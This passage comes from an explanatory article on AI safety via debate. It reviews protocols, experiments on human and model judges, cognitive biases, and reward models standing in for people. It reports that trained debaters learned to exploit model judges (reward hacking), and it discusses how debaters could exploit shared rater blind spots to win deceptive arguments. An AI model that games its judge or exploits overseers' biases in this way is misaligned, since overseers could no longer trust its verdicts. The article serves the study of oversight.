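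If ε is 0.1 percent, Bob can rewrite 10 of the answers about the 10,000 clauses. He needs to change only one, so Alice can't win approval for any contract of this length, however good it is. In the argument built from papers, Bob can rewrite 970 of the 970,299 final answers, but he would need to change 4,913, so Alice wins. The team explained in a comment on its research agenda that it aims to detect when a choice of errors could flip the answer, and to report uncertainty in those cases.

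Bob can't write down his verdict on every possible question, so UK AISI suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a question, and he returns to his saved state after each answer. The verifier tests him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, and UK AISI isn't sure what the rule would achieve if the debaters had limited computing power.

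A bigger problem is deciding which questions to measure the error rate ε on. People may misjudge only 0.1 percent of the questions that come up in ordinary legal work, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that never come up in that work. People could be wrong about most of those without exceeding the 0.1 percent. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that debates produce, which they can collect from the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

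One commenter asked how an experiment could measure ε when nobody has the true answers. A respondent said that larger, more expert teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though the respondent admitted that this would set ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe. Another objection was that the questions relevant to a single dispute may be such a small share of all questions that Bob could reject them all.

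The Alignment Project lists a version of this problem as open for prover-estimator debate, namely whether Bob could block queries that exploit systematic human bias.

### How accurately people settle a dispute

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether people answer correctly on subjects they don't know well. They recruited 507 people for five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only supported research into them. In the basic debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, and participants then chose again.

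Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate. When a single AI system argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate therefore helped, but people still got more than 40 percent of the questions wrong, over 400 times the error rate in the contract example. The comparison is harsh because the participants were not experts and the false statements were meant to be plausible, while a query to H should be narrower and go to someone qualified.

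Letting H answer "I don't know" would help only if people could tell when they were likely to be wrong. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 made up only 28 percent of the sample and were still wrong 25 percent of the time.

Carro and colleagues also combined participants' answers by vote. After the debate, a simple vote was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for individuals in the pooled data. Groups of three with independent errors would have reached about 67 percent. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

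Language models share mistakes too. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models judged 89.61 percent of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model. Three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 97 percent.

H's answer is supposed to depend only on the question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's judgments also depend on how an argument is presented. Each of 369 people read one of 68 AI debates about four detective stories and chose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely on what they hear first.

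These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. Only 30 percent of participants could identify the side that used the technique. These participants chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

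Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. However, each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and some of the gap could come from the stories themselves.

These participants read six speeches, whereas a rater in doubly efficient debate sees a short question and none of the argument. That should keep out much, but not all, of the rhetoric. If Alice drafts the contract, the question quotes her clause, and she controls the clause's length, jargon and framing.

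One result supports asking judges narrow factual questions. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful readers are more likely to focus on physical evidence.

Earlier experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalyzed other work on simple oversight protocols and concluded that some of the protocols' success probably came from human evaluators knowing things the models didn't.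 This knowledge advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Whether debaters find flaws and predict people

The protocols also need a Bob who can find a false step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with language models in every role. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with five pairings of debaters and judges.

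In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, and judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it did not change the judge's score. Judges in these two pairings also checked solutions much less often with a critic, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

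Doubly efficient debate guards against a lazy judge by requiring the verifier to carry out the disputed step, but it has no comparable protection against a weak Bob. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which is encouraging for cross-examination, where Bob makes only one objection. However, their critics judged whole solutions and didn't have to name the exact false step. A more direct test could use *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of solutions with annotated errors.

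In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy drops sharply. The halving protocol takes up to 14 rounds for 10,000 clauses, although each round requires a calculation rather than a new argument.

Little direct evidence exists on how well models predict the answers of a particular group of experts. Elasky and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that strong language models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy, a debater would mispredict the experts' answers on 2,000 of the 10,000 clauses. Preferences between chatbot answers are often a matter of taste, so predictions about contract clauses could be much more accurate. But the error rate would have to be about 20,000 times lower for an honest Alice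 to have a 90 percent chance of producing a perfect transcript.

### When a reward model replaces people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a network trained on a limited sample of human judgments to imitate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's oracle is therefore likely to be flawed in practice.

Queries to a reward model take almost no effort, so the query count no longer measures human work, which goes into labeling the model's training data instead. If the model returns a probability, the verifier can read it directly instead of estimating it from 19.9 million samples. The theorems still hold, but they guarantee agreement with the reward model rather than with people.

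A tired lawyer who approves a bad clause may reject it the next day, but a reward model that makes the same mistake will make it every time, so asking again doesn't help. A debater that discovers the mistake once can exploit it in every later debate. Irving compares this to training a Go program against a single fixed opponent. The program learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and becomes a bad player.

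Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained language models with another model as judge. They note that convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the task, a problem called reward hacking. Debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters against a weaker model judge. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

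Results for people may not carry over to model judges. In tests by Carro and colleagues without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. Expanding panels from three models to seven did not reliably improve results.

Developers can limit the damage by sending a random sample of disputed questions to people. If 100,000 debates each end in a query, checking 5 percent of them costs $80,000 at the lawyers' rate. The sample shows how often the reward model's answers differ from the lawyers' on the questions that debaters steer toward, but it can't reveal mistakes that the lawyers also make.

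### The case against relying on human judges

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research involves many tasks without clear evaluation criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed. They expect the results to contain undetected errors, and they add that debate may not solve this because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving co-wrote the paper, so this criticism comes from within the field.

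Training makes the problem worse because it searches for arguments that win. If raters share a few blind spots, arguments that exploit them will win reliably, and stronger debaters will find more such arguments. The resulting verdicts look the same as correct ones, and nobody can measure how often this happens on questions whose true answers are unknown.

One reply is that an exhaustive human check would make the same mistakes, and a system trained to please the lawyers directly would exploit the same blind spots. An honest Bob makes those blind spots harder to exploit by choosing the clause on which lawyers are most likely to detect Alice's deception. The experiment by Carro and colleagues supports the comparison, since debate improved people's judgments and a single AI adviser didn't. This is a good reason to prefer debate to one-sided advice, but it doesn't make the verdicts reliable.

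Li and colleagues' protocol rejects fragile arguments, which works when mistakes are rare and spread out. But if people share a misconception about a whole field, it can affect every paper in the argument at once. A commenter on UK AISI's research agenda objected more generally that every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of people. The team replied that a limit on the share of wrong answers is still a big assumption, but a weaker one than unbiased errors.

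Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, as some researchers have proposed for courtrooms. No one has tested whether these would help people judge AI debates.

Because some errors will remain, UK AISI limits its safety case to low-stakes contexts. If 0.1 percent of approved drafts are bad, a company that signs 10,000 of them will have about ten bad contracts. That may be acceptable for office leases, but not if a single contract could bankrupt the company.
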